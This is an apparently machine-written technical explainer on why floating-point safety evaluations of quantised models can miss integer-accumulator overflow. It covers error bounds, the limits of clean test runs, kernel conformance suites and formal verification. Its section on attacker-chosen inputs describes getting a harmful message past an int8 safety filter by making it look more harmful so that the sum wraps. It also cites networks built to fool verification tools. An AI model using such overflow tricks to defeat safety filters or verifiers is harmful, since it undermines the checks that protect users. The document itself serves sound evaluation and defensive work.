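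Changes to individual answers are more likely. If refusing and complying are almost equally likely at the start of an answer, a tiny numerical difference can decide which the model does. A single recorded refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model would also refuse when run with another kernel, particularly if refusal was only slightly more likely than compliance. If the int8 model complies with a prompt that the original refused, that one case doesn't show that quantisation made the model less safe or that a sum overflowed.

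## When a floating-point safety evaluation misses integer failures

A floating-point safety evaluation tests a different program from the integer model that users run. Its result holds for the integer model if the two programs' outputs are close enough to give the same decision in every case. Rounding errors are often small enough for this, but overflow can change the outputs much more, and a floating-point test doesn't perform the integer sums that overflow.

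### Three parts of the gap

The table lists four versions of one network, each of which changes one thing about the version above it.

| Version | What changes | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | | |
| Simulated quantisation | Weights and activations round to the integer grid | Rounding |
| Integer model with an accumulator that never overflows | The kernel adds integers, then applies scales and rounds in its own way | Epilogue |
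| Deployed integer model | The accumulator has its real width | Overflow |

The three errors add up to the whole gap:

deployed score = full-precision score + rounding error + epilogue error + overflow error

Kern and colleagues similarly split the error of their encrypted networks into the error from replacing activation functions with polynomials and the error that encryption adds.

In the message filter from the earlier example, rounding added 0.001 to the output and overflow subtracted 7.268. (The example left out the epilogue's rounding.) An evaluator who ran the filter in floating point would see only the full-precision output of 4.383, well on the harmful side of zero.

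### When a decision carries over

Suppose none of a classifier's scores changes by more than η. The winning score can fall by η while the runner-up rises by η, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2η. If the margin is larger than 2η, the decision can't change. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) states this rule for a classifier's raw scores, and *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) proves it for probabilities.

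Here η has to cover all three errors. Suppose a classifier gives "harmful" a score of 3.1 and "harmless" 1.9, so the margin is 1.2, and that rounding can move each score by at most 0.3 and the epilogue by at most 0.02. If nothing overflows, the margin can shrink by at most twice their sum, 0.64, so the decision carries over. With a margin of 0.5, it might change.

The proof for probabilities also limits how many labels can change across a whole set of inputs. For any threshold t, the share of changed labels is at most

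(share of inputs with a margin of 2t or less) + (average error) / t

where an input's error is the largest change in any of its probabilities. If 3% of inputs have a margin of 0.1 or less and the average error is 0.001, then t = 0.05 gives a limit of 3% + 2% = 5%. A developer therefore needs to know the margins as well as the size of the errors.

Margins predict most of the observed changes. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it towards the better ones. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, 88.9% to 100% of the changed decisions had margins below twice the typical size of the quantisation error.

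Individual errors can exceed the typical error. When ordinary language models acted as judges, some decisions changed even though their margins were three to five times the typical error. For one small judge, a formula that assumed normally distributed errors predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Average accuracy can stay almost the same when individual decisions change. Rounding to 4 bits changed 6.37% of a larger judge's decisions but moved its accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, because 96 decisions became right and 94 became wrong.

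### Why a wrapped sum is different

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, s_w/2, and each activation by at most s_x/2, as long as the quantiser doesn't clip them. The error in one dot product is therefore at most

(s_x/2) · Σ|w| + (s_w/2) · Σ|x| + K · s_w · s_x / 4

where w and x are the real values before rounding. For neuron A in the message filter, this comes to 0.066, and the actual error was 0.007. Smaller steps reduce the bound, so a developer can buy a smaller error with more bits.

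A wrapped sum is wrong by at least 2^P · s_w · s_x, which is the width of the accumulator's whole range in real units. For neuron A with a 16-bit accumulator, that is 13.107, about 200 times the rounding bound. Two scores that fit in that range always differ by less than 13.107, so no margin between them can absorb a wrap. Smaller quantisation steps don't help, because they turn the same real values into larger integers, which are more likely to overflow. The only useful bound on overflow error is zero, which a designer can establish by proving that the sum fits in the accumulator.

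Rounding and overflow also tend to change different decisions. Rounding changes close ones, while overflow requires a large sum, which in a safety filter can mean strong evidence of harm. The wrapping filter misclassified the message with a full-precision output of 4.383, but it classifies the message correctly if every activation is 10% smaller, which lowers the full-precision output to 3.945. An evaluator who rechecked only the closest decisions would miss this failure.

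To bound a network's rounding error, an analyst has to track it through every layer, because each layer can enlarge the errors it receives. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) presents a tool that does this. It tries to prove that, for all inputs in a chosen region, the quantised network's score for the predicted class stays within a set distance of the full-precision score. In a tiny three-layer example with 4-bit values, the largest difference was 0.067, or 0.044 if only the weights were integers. The main tests used networks of 310 to 4,890 neurons, which are very small compared with a language model.

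The tool's integer network adds its products exactly and then clamps the result. A proof from the tool therefore covers rounding and clipping but not overflow in the real accumulator, which has to be ruled out separately.

Epilogue errors are usually tiny, but they can also affect a proof. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), numerical differences between floating-point implementations are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verification tools produce. It adds that ONNX model files lack the implementation detail needed to verify a network at this level.

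### Conditions that make the evaluation a poor guide

Overflow can change a result only if the accumulator is too narrow to hold the worst-case sum and nobody has proved that the trained weights keep the sums in range. Other conditions make failures more likely or harder to notice.

A narrow accumulator makes overflow possible but not certain, and the width that matters is that of the narrowest register anywhere in the sum.

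If every channel is known to meet the l1 limit, even a 16-bit accumulator adds no overflow error, and the floating-point result is as good a guide as with 32 bits. A good test score is not enough to show that the sums fit in the accumulator.

Inputs that differ from the calibration data can produce larger sums even though the quantiser clips each activation to 8 bits. Suppose 20 of the activations feeding a neuron reach 255 on the calibration images and 60 do on a new kind of image. If their weights are similar and have the same sign, their contribution to the sum roughly triples. Evidence from the encrypted networks is mixed on how often new inputs push values out of range.

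Unfamiliar inputs can also make rounding matter more. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compressed a small model that chooses between options. The margin was below one for 4% of items of the kind the model was built for and 59% of items from public datasets. This difference explained much of why the same compression changed more decisions on the public datasets. A floating-point evaluation on familiar inputs may therefore overstate how well its results carry over.

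Simulated quantisation removes one part of the gap, because the test includes the rounding, but it can give false confidence about the rest. A simulated int8 test of the message filter would give 4.384 and the right label, and the evaluator could truthfully say that the filter was tested at 8 bits. Hamadouche and Hussain warn that idealised models of quantisation often hide failures of fixed-point arithmetic, such as wrapping.

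Even results from testing the integer model itself may not hold for a different processor or kernel, as the saturated sums on older x86 processors show. The evaluator may not know which kernel ran. Chen notes that a serving engine chooses the kernel while loading the model, using hardware checks, environment variables and rules of thumb, and that model cards don't record the choice.

Finally, failures may be rare overall but concentrated on certain inputs. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of methods that quantise only the weights, to 3 or 4 bits. The two methods in a pair tended to produce large errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors. The size of the full-precision model's internal values helped predict which texts these were. Because only the weights were quantised, these errors came from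 rounding rather than overflow. Overflow may be concentrated too, since it needs large sums, but the experiment doesn't test this or show whether harmful requests are among the vulnerable texts.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 inputs on the integer model, using the same processor and kernel as the users, and finds no failures. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000 and smaller when p is higher, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. For any large number n of tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n.

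| Tests with no failure | 95% upper limit | Failures this allows in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failure, so the runs could not show whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

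The value of a clean result also depends on how common the failure would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a benchmark of 520 prompts. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those rates.

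Running the same 10,000 inputs in floating point gives no upper bound on how often the device overflows. All 10,000 would pass whether the device overflowed on none of them, one in a thousand or every one. By Kaur's measure, a result that is equally likely for a safe system and an unsafe one is not evidence for either. The floating-point run still helps show what the model has learned, and its margins help identify which decisions rounding might change.

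Even on the integer model, the overall limit can hide a high failure rate on harmful requests. If only 200 of the 10,000 test inputs are harmful, the limit for those inputs is 3/200, or 1.5%. In 10 million requests with the same mix, 200,000 would be harmful, and the model could fail on 3,000 of them, which is as many failures as the overall limit allows across all 10 million.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 10,000 inputs are 100 prompts with 100 paraphrases each, and paraphrases of a prompt nearly always pass or fail together, the evaluator has effectively run about 100 tests, and the limit is then about 3%.

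In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast the risk across a larger number of queries. They measure the probability that each query produces a harmful output, even if the model usually refuses, and extrapolate how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

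The method depends on the highest probabilities following a predictable trend. Overflow may not affect that trend before it occurs, because a signed 16-bit register stores 32,767 correctly but stores 32,768 as -32,768, an error of 65,536. If none of the 900 queries causes overflow, there is little reason to expect their probabilities to reveal that other queries would.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

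The limit of 3 in 10,000 assumes that users' inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs because they cause failures. Suppose overflow defeats a safety filter on one input in a million. A random test of 10,000 inputs would miss the problem 99% of the time. An attacker who finds one such input can reuse it, and the filter will fail every time.

Kern and colleagues searched for out-of-range values in a way that an attacker might copy to find these inputs. On the USPS digits, rotations of up to 23 degrees, shifts and slight noise raised the share of images that pushed values out of range from 5.18% to 12.30%. They ran the search on the original network because the polynomial version was too unstable to search. Someone with a model's full-precision weights might similarly find inputs that cause overflow without having the device. Kern and colleagues note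 that an honest user could also supply such images by accident.

If a filter's sum wraps on overflow, an attacker might get a message through by making it look more harmful, since that could push the sum past the register's limit. A tester who expects attackers to disguise their messages might never try this.

A worst-case bound still holds against an attacker because it covers every input. A targeted search can also provide more evidence than random tests if it is good at telling unsafe systems from safe ones. In Kaur's example, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so one unsuccessful search shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. About 4,400 random prompts without a failure would provide the same evidence if the unsafe system failed on one in 1,000 and the safe one on half as many. But a search that runs only the floating-point model can't trigger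 an integer overflow, however skilled the attackers are.

### Two illustrations

These two deployments are invented, but their arithmetic follows the bounds and error sizes worked out earlier.

In the first case, a company tests a language model in 16-bit floating point and then serves an int8 version on GPUs that add products in 32 bits. The model's layers are no deeper than those in Chen's int8 models, so they have zero overflow error on every prompt, including an attacker's. If attention also runs in int8, the company has to check the sums in attention separately.

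Rounding could still make the evaluation too optimistic. Suppose the original model refused 9,900 of 10,000 harmful requests, but in 300 of those refusals it was only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply. If rounding made the model comply with all 300, the refusal rate would fall from 99% to 96%. This estimate is rough because some less balanced decisions could also change, but the floating-point evaluation still gives the company a reasonable idea of which requests to check.

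In the second deployment, a manufacturer fits a machine with a camera and a small classifier that stops the machine when a person comes near. The classifier runs on a chip with 16-bit accumulators that wrap. One of the classifier's neurons, which responds strongly to people, has 256 weights with an average magnitude of 20, so their l1 norm is 5,120. With unsigned 8-bit activations, a norm above 257 allows overflow even if the weights sum to zero. This neuron's norm is about 20 times that limit, so some combination of activations would make it overflow.

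In ordinary light, the neuron's total reaches about 24,000. A person in a reflective jacket raises it to 36,000, which wraps to −29,536, and ReLU turns that into zero. If the classifier relies on this neuron to detect people, the machine keeps running. The model would pass a floating-point test even if the test included thousands of pictures of reflective jackets. It would also pass a test on the chip that included no such pictures.

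Suppose the manufacturer does run 10,000 representative images on the chip and sees no failure. The camera takes ten pictures a second, or 864,000 a day, so the limit of 3 in 10,000 allows about 260 failures a day. These failures would probably come in runs, because consecutive pictures show the same jacket in the same light. The classifier could then miss one person for several seconds.

### What standard int8 inference rules out

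Standard int8 inference uses 32-bit accumulators, which rule out wraparound at current layer depths, and this is the best reason not to worry about it. Known losses of safety after quantisation, such as those reported in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, have other causes. An evaluator with little time could reasonably rerun the safety tests on the quantised model without checking for wraparound.

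For a language model on a GPU, this is good advice once someone has confirmed the layer depths and the kernel. It doesn't apply to FPGA designs and neuromorphic chips with narrow accumulators, kernels that add tiles in 16 bits without a bound, or chips whose top bits become unreliable at low voltage. Older x86 processors can also saturate their 16-bit sums. Rounding and epilogue differences remain everywhere.

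No one knows how often overflow would cause a safety failure on hardware with narrow accumulators. No published study appears to have measured refusals, or any other safety behaviour, in a model whose accumulator overflows. Ni and colleagues measured image classification, Xie and colleagues added object detection, and Colbert and colleagues tested language models on perplexity and reasoning. The argument that overflow could disable a safety filter therefore relies on arithmetic and on experiments with image networks.

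## How to test the integer model that is deployed

A developer can test an integer model in four steps, from least to most demanding: calculate whether each layer's sums can overflow, record how large the sums get on test inputs, compare the kernel's results with an exact calculation that uses more bits, and repeat the safety evaluation on the device. The overflow calculation covers every possible input, but only the repeated safety evaluation measures the model's behaviour, and only on the inputs it includes.

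### Calculate the bound from the final weights

For each output of each layer, the developer adds up the positive weights and, separately, the magnitudes of the negative ones. Call these totals S⁺ and S⁻. If the activations run from −a to b, the sum of products can't go above

b · S⁺ + a · S⁻

or below −(a · S⁺ + b · S⁻). Both limits have to fit in the accumulator, with and without the bias.

In the message filter from the earlier example, neuron A's weights are 120, 95 and 112, which add up to 327. With activations from −127 to 127, its total can reach 41,529, which is too large for a signed 16-bit register. Neuron B's weights add up to 127, so its total can't exceed 16,129. This calculation identifies the neuron that made the filter pass a harmful message, without running the filter on any messages.

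The developer should calculate the overflow bound from the weights and biases that the kernel receives, because some libraries change them when they load the model. The calculation must also match the way the kernel adds. For example, the condition Chen uses for GPU layers, 16,256 · K < 2³¹, doesn't rule out saturation on an older x86 processor that limits the sum of each pair of products to 16 bits. Attention needs a separate bound because it has no fixed weights to add up.

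If every output passes, those layers can't overflow. If an output fails, the developer can widen the accumulator, change the weights, or measure how large the sums get in practice.

### Record the largest sums on test inputs

The developer measures the sums by capturing the integer activations that enter each layer and repeating the dot products in a wider format. Chen used 64-bit floating point, which represents every integer up to 2⁵³ exactly, far more than these layers need.

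Reading the totals from the accumulator itself would not reveal overflow, because a wrapped total looks like any other. For example, neuron A's total of 36,340 would appear in the log as −29,196.

If the hardware saturates, the developer also has to record the running totals in the order the kernel adds the products, because a running total can be clipped even when the final total is within range. For a kernel that works in tiles, the log should include each tile's total.

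The test inputs should include some that are likely to produce large sums, which for a safety filter means blatantly harmful messages as well as borderline ones. A single sum outside the range proves that a real input causes overflow. Even if every sum fits, a layer that failed the bound might still overflow on an input that wasn't tested.

### Compare the kernel with a wider exact reference

The kernel may not behave as documented, so the developer next runs it and a simple reference program on the same integers and scales and compares the results. The reference program can be slow, but it should keep its totals in 64 bits.

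A 64-bit reference is a better check than a second fast kernel, which can overflow in the same way. Two kernels with 16-bit wrapping accumulators would both get −29,196 for neuron A, even if they added its products in different orders, so comparing them would not reveal the overflow. Comparing either one with the 64-bit reference would, because the reference gives 36,340.

Random test matrices are not enough to test for overflow, because their positive and negative products mostly cancel. If weights and activations are spread evenly from −127 to 127, a sum of 4,096 products typically has a magnitude of around 350,000, about 0.5% of the largest possible total. The developer should also test matrices of extreme values with matching signs, which produce the largest possible sums.

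### A test of the tests

In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen combined several of these ideas into a conformance suite, a set of checks for deciding whether one int8 kernel can replace another.

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Both kernels receive the same integers and scales |
| Overflow bound | 16,256 · K < 2³¹ |
| Range | Every observed total is at most 2²⁴ in magnitude, so 32-bit floating point can hold it exactly |
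| Accumulators | The two integer totals are identical |
| Power-of-two scales | The outputs are identical when every scale is a power of two |
| Tolerance | With ordinary scales, the outputs differ by at most one bfloat16 step |
| Token risk | The margin between the top two tokens predicts how often the kernels choose different ones |

Chen had run the suite only on kernels presumed correct, so nobody knew whether it would catch a faulty one. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen therefore introduced faults on purpose. The experiment replayed activations from all 196 int8 layers of Qwen3-1.7B through a reference pipeline, using both ordinary and power-of-two scales. Most faults affected one output, 1% of outputs or all of them. The experiment had 8,232 test cases, which the paper calls cells.

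| Fault | Cells | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scales rounded to bfloat16 before use | 1,176 | 0 |
| Extra rounding between the two scale multiplications | 1,176 | 0 |
| Scales multiplied in a different order | 1,176 | 0 |
| A scale applied inside the sum, which makes it a floating-point sum | 1,176 | 0 |
| Output cut off instead of rounded to nearest | 1,176 | 494 |
| 32-bit accumulator overflows | 392 | 392 |
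| Total exceeds 2²⁴ | 392 | 392 |
| Kernels receive different inputs | 1,176 | 1,176 |
| No fault (control) | 392 | 0 |

The first five rows are epilogue faults, four of which no check caught in any cell. In many cells the fault changed no output. Multiplying the scales in a different order, for example, changed an output in only 205 of the 1,176 cells. But cutting off the output changed results in 478 cells with ordinary scales, and the suite missed all of them.

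The suite misses these faults because each moves an output by at most one bfloat16 step. Two correct kernels can also differ by one step, so the tolerance has to allow it. By contrast, feeding the kernels different inputs often moved outputs by dozens to tens of thousands of steps.

Chen predicted which checks would catch which faults, and the full run matched every prediction. However, Chen had corrected three predictions after a trial on two layers, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The corrections don't affect which faults went uncaught. Chen also withdrew the earlier claim that the suite can show that two kernels are interchangeable.

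A developer can therefore use the suite to check for overflow and mismatched inputs, but a pass doesn't mean the model will produce the same text. Differences of one step between Chen's two correct kernels were enough to produce different continuations. The token-risk check remains untested because the experiment ran single layers and produced no token scores.

### Why comparing outputs can miss an overflow

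Chen caused overflow by increasing the reduction depth until the 32-bit accumulator wrapped. The overflow bound, range and accumulator checks each detected the overflow in all 392 cells. The two checks that compare outputs never detected it, although it changed at least one output in every cell.

The paper doesn't explain why, but both sides probably wrapped to the same wrong total, so their outputs agreed to within the usual rounding error.

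In that situation the accumulators would match as well, so a check that only compares two kernels' totals would also miss the overflow. The check may have worked in Chen's experiment because the reference pipeline supplied an exact total to compare with. A developer with two production kernels and no wider reference can't rely on having an exact total.

The bound check doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on the layer's depth rather than on agreement between kernels. It rejects any layer with more than 132,104 products, even if the real sums stay small, but for a safety check a possible false alarm is better than a missed overflow.

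### Power-of-two scales

With power-of-two scales, scaling needs no rounding unless the result is extremely large or small, so the developer can require the outputs of two kernels to match exactly instead of allowing a tolerance.

Chen's first attempt made the kernels agree but raised the model's perplexity by 157%. Chen later traced nearly all of the increase to a mistake in the method, which had rounded the stored scales without recalculating the integer weights.

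The weights in the first worked example, 0.42, −0.90 and 0.17, were stored as 59, −127 and 24 with a scale of 0.007087. If the scale is rounded to the nearest power of two, 2⁻⁷ or 0.0078125, the same integers represent 0.46, −0.99 and 0.19, which are all about 10% too large. Other channels would be off by different factors, some by as much as 41%. Recalculating the integers for the new scale gives 54, −115 and 22, which match the original weights to two decimals.

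Chen then quantised three Qwen3 models again from their original weights, using power-of-two weight scales. The table compares the CUTLASS and Triton kernels before and after the change. Each continuation was 64 tokens long.

| Model | Identical layers, ordinary scales | Identical layers, power-of-two scales | Identical continuations, ordinary scales | Identical continuations, power-of-two scales | Change in perplexity |
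|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8 of 196 | 196 of 196 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.32% |
| 8B | 10 of 252 | 252 of 252 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | −0.28% |
| 14B | Not measured | Not measured | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.48% |

Only the increase at 14 billion parameters is larger than sampling error would explain, and its 90% interval reaches 0.76%. Chen measured speed only on the smallest model, on a machine shared with other work. Prompt processing ranged from 9.6% slower to 1.4% faster, and text generation hardly changed.

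A safety result measured with one of these two kernels should carry over to the other if the rest of the software stays the same. Changing the serving engine, however, can change the generated text. With the scales from the first attempt, Chen found that vLLM and another engine, SGLang, agreed on only one of eight continuations.

The evaluator also has to run the safety tests on the power-of-two version, because its weights differ from those of the ordinary int8 model. Power-of-two scales do not prevent overflow. If both kernels wrap to the same total, the scales make their wrong outputs match exactly.

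### Repeat the safety evaluation on the deployed build

The most resource-intensive step is to run the safety evaluation on the same model file, software and processor that users will have. The evaluator should use the same prompts and judge as in the full-precision test, and count how many answers changed from safe to unsafe and how many changed the other way. The evaluator should also run extra tests on the inputs that produce the largest sums and the decisions with the smallest margins.

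The evaluator also needs a record of what ran. For the comparison of next-token choices, Chen stored the engine version, the kernel's name as it appeared in the engine's log, and digital fingerprints of the model and prompts. The analysis program did not compare two runs if a required field was missing or didn't match.

The graphics driver belongs in this record too. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, explain that the driver finishes compiling some GPU programs when it loads them. A driver update can therefore change the exact output of an unedited program. Yang and colleagues built a tool that can prove two compiled kernels return identical bits. It deals with floating-point arithmetic, so it could help with epilogues but doesn't address integer overflow.

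If the integer model does worse in the evaluation than the full-precision model, the developer can find the cause by running the failed inputs through the intermediate versions. For the message filter, the output stays near 4.38 until the accumulator is narrowed to 16 bits, so the cause is overflow. If simulated quantisation had already given the wrong label, the cause would have been rounding.

When a device is too slow to run a full safety evaluation, a developer can write an emulator that reproduces the device's integer arithmetic on a server, including the accumulator's width, the overflow rule and the epilogue's rounding. The developer can check the emulator by running a sample of inputs on both and comparing the outputs.

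A statistical test can also measure how closely two versions of a classifier agree. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for models that a compiler has optimised for particular hardware. The test runs the original and compiled models on random inputs and counts how often their labels differ. It stops once there is enough evidence that the rate of disagreement is below a chosen threshold or clearly above it. If it reaches a set number of inputs first, it reports that the evidence is insufficient.

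This third outcome keeps the evaluator from drawing too strong a conclusion from a short test with no disagreements. Li and colleagues ran 840 checks with a threshold of 1 in 1,000. They classed the rate as acceptable in 817 checks and too high in 4, and the other 19 were inconclusive.

Each check sampled small random changes to a single starting input, so its result doesn't extend to the full variety of inputs that users supply. If an evaluator used this method to compare an integer model with its full-precision original, the disagreements would include those caused by rounding. Comparing the integer model with one that has a wider accumulator and the same epilogue would isolate the disagreements caused by overflow.

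### Formal verification

Tests cover only the inputs that someone runs. Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a chosen region, for example every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. The developer describes the network and the requirement as a logical formula. A program called a solver then looks for an input that breaks the requirement, and either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

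The proof applies only to the arithmetic in the formula. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give a small example:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

Suppose the output must never fall below 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498, exact arithmetic gives 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, which meets the requirement. In fixed-point arithmetic with six fractional bits, the inputs become 0.734375 and 0.484375, and the output falls to about 2.69, which violates the requirement even though nothing has overflowed.

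Someone can also design a network to exploit differences between the arithmetic assumed in a proof and the arithmetic the machine performs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the machine's floating-point operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verification tool the researchers tested. According to *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), developers mostly verify networks on servers and similar machines, and the guarantees can fail to hold when they move the model to a small device.

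Some researchers include the device's arithmetic in the formula they verify. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether any input leads to a forbidden output when the network computes in a given number format. The methods below differ in how closely their arithmetic matches that of an integer model.

| Method | Arithmetic in the proof | Networks tested |
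|---|---|---|
| Sena and colleagues | Fixed point with wraparound | Up to hundreds of neurons |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Exact integer sums, with enough bits to prevent overflow | 52,650 weights and biases at 6 bits |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | Integer weights converted back to floating point | 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons at 4 to 8 bits |

Sena and colleagues translate the network into C code and replace each addition and multiplication with a fixed-point version. Because their arithmetic wraps, the solver can in principle find an input that causes an overflow and, as a result, a wrong answer. They verified networks with hundreds of neurons in under an hour. However, their code keeps the accumulator in the same format as the weights and inputs. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) describes a later tool from the same group, which also requires one precision throughout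 the network. An ordinary int8 layer doesn't meet this requirement, because its accumulator is much wider than its weights.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, model the wider accumulator. They add the integer products exactly, then round and clamp the result as the quantised network would. Earlier work bounded the number of bits using only the number formats, which gives 23 bits for the longest sum in their 6-bit network. Henzinger and colleagues use fewer bits by calculating the range each sum can reach, but still allow enough to hold that range.

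Their proofs therefore apply to a device only if its accumulator is at least that wide. A developer can check this by comparing the calculated ranges with the range the device's accumulator can hold. The calculated ranges also account for what the earlier layers can produce, so they may show that a sum cannot overflow even if it fails the simpler bound based on one layer's weights.

Henzinger and colleagues tested whether small changes to images of handwritten digits could alter the network's answer. The solver settled all 99 cases when each pixel could change by at most one unit, and 56% of cases when the limit was four units. They also proved that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, so researchers believe it is harder than verifying the same kind of network in ideal real-number arithmetic, which is NP-complete.

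Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, consider a different threat, in which an attacker who can disturb a computer's memory may be able to flip a single stored bit. This can turn a weight of 85 into −43. Their tool is designed to prove that no such change would alter the network's answers for inputs in a given region. It handles networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons, but it assumes weight-only quantisation, where the device converts the weights back to floating point before computing. Its proofs therefore don't cover an integer accumulator of any width.

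All these networks are tiny by current standards. Qwen3-1.7B has about 32,000 times as many parameters as the one Henzinger and colleagues verified. For a language model, the practical option is a simpler proof that its sums fit in the accumulator. Full verification is more realistic for a small classifier on a microcontroller or FPGA, where narrow accumulators are also more common.

*Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) describes another kind of guarantee for classifiers. The method adds random integer noise to an input many times, runs the integer network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough margin, then, with high statistical confidence, no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result of the vote.

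The proof treats the network as a black box, so it would hold even if some of the sums overflowed, provided that the votes came from the deployed integer model. But it guarantees only that the answer will stay the same. If overflow makes a safety filter classify a harmful message as harmless on nearly every noisy copy, the method will certify the wrong answer.
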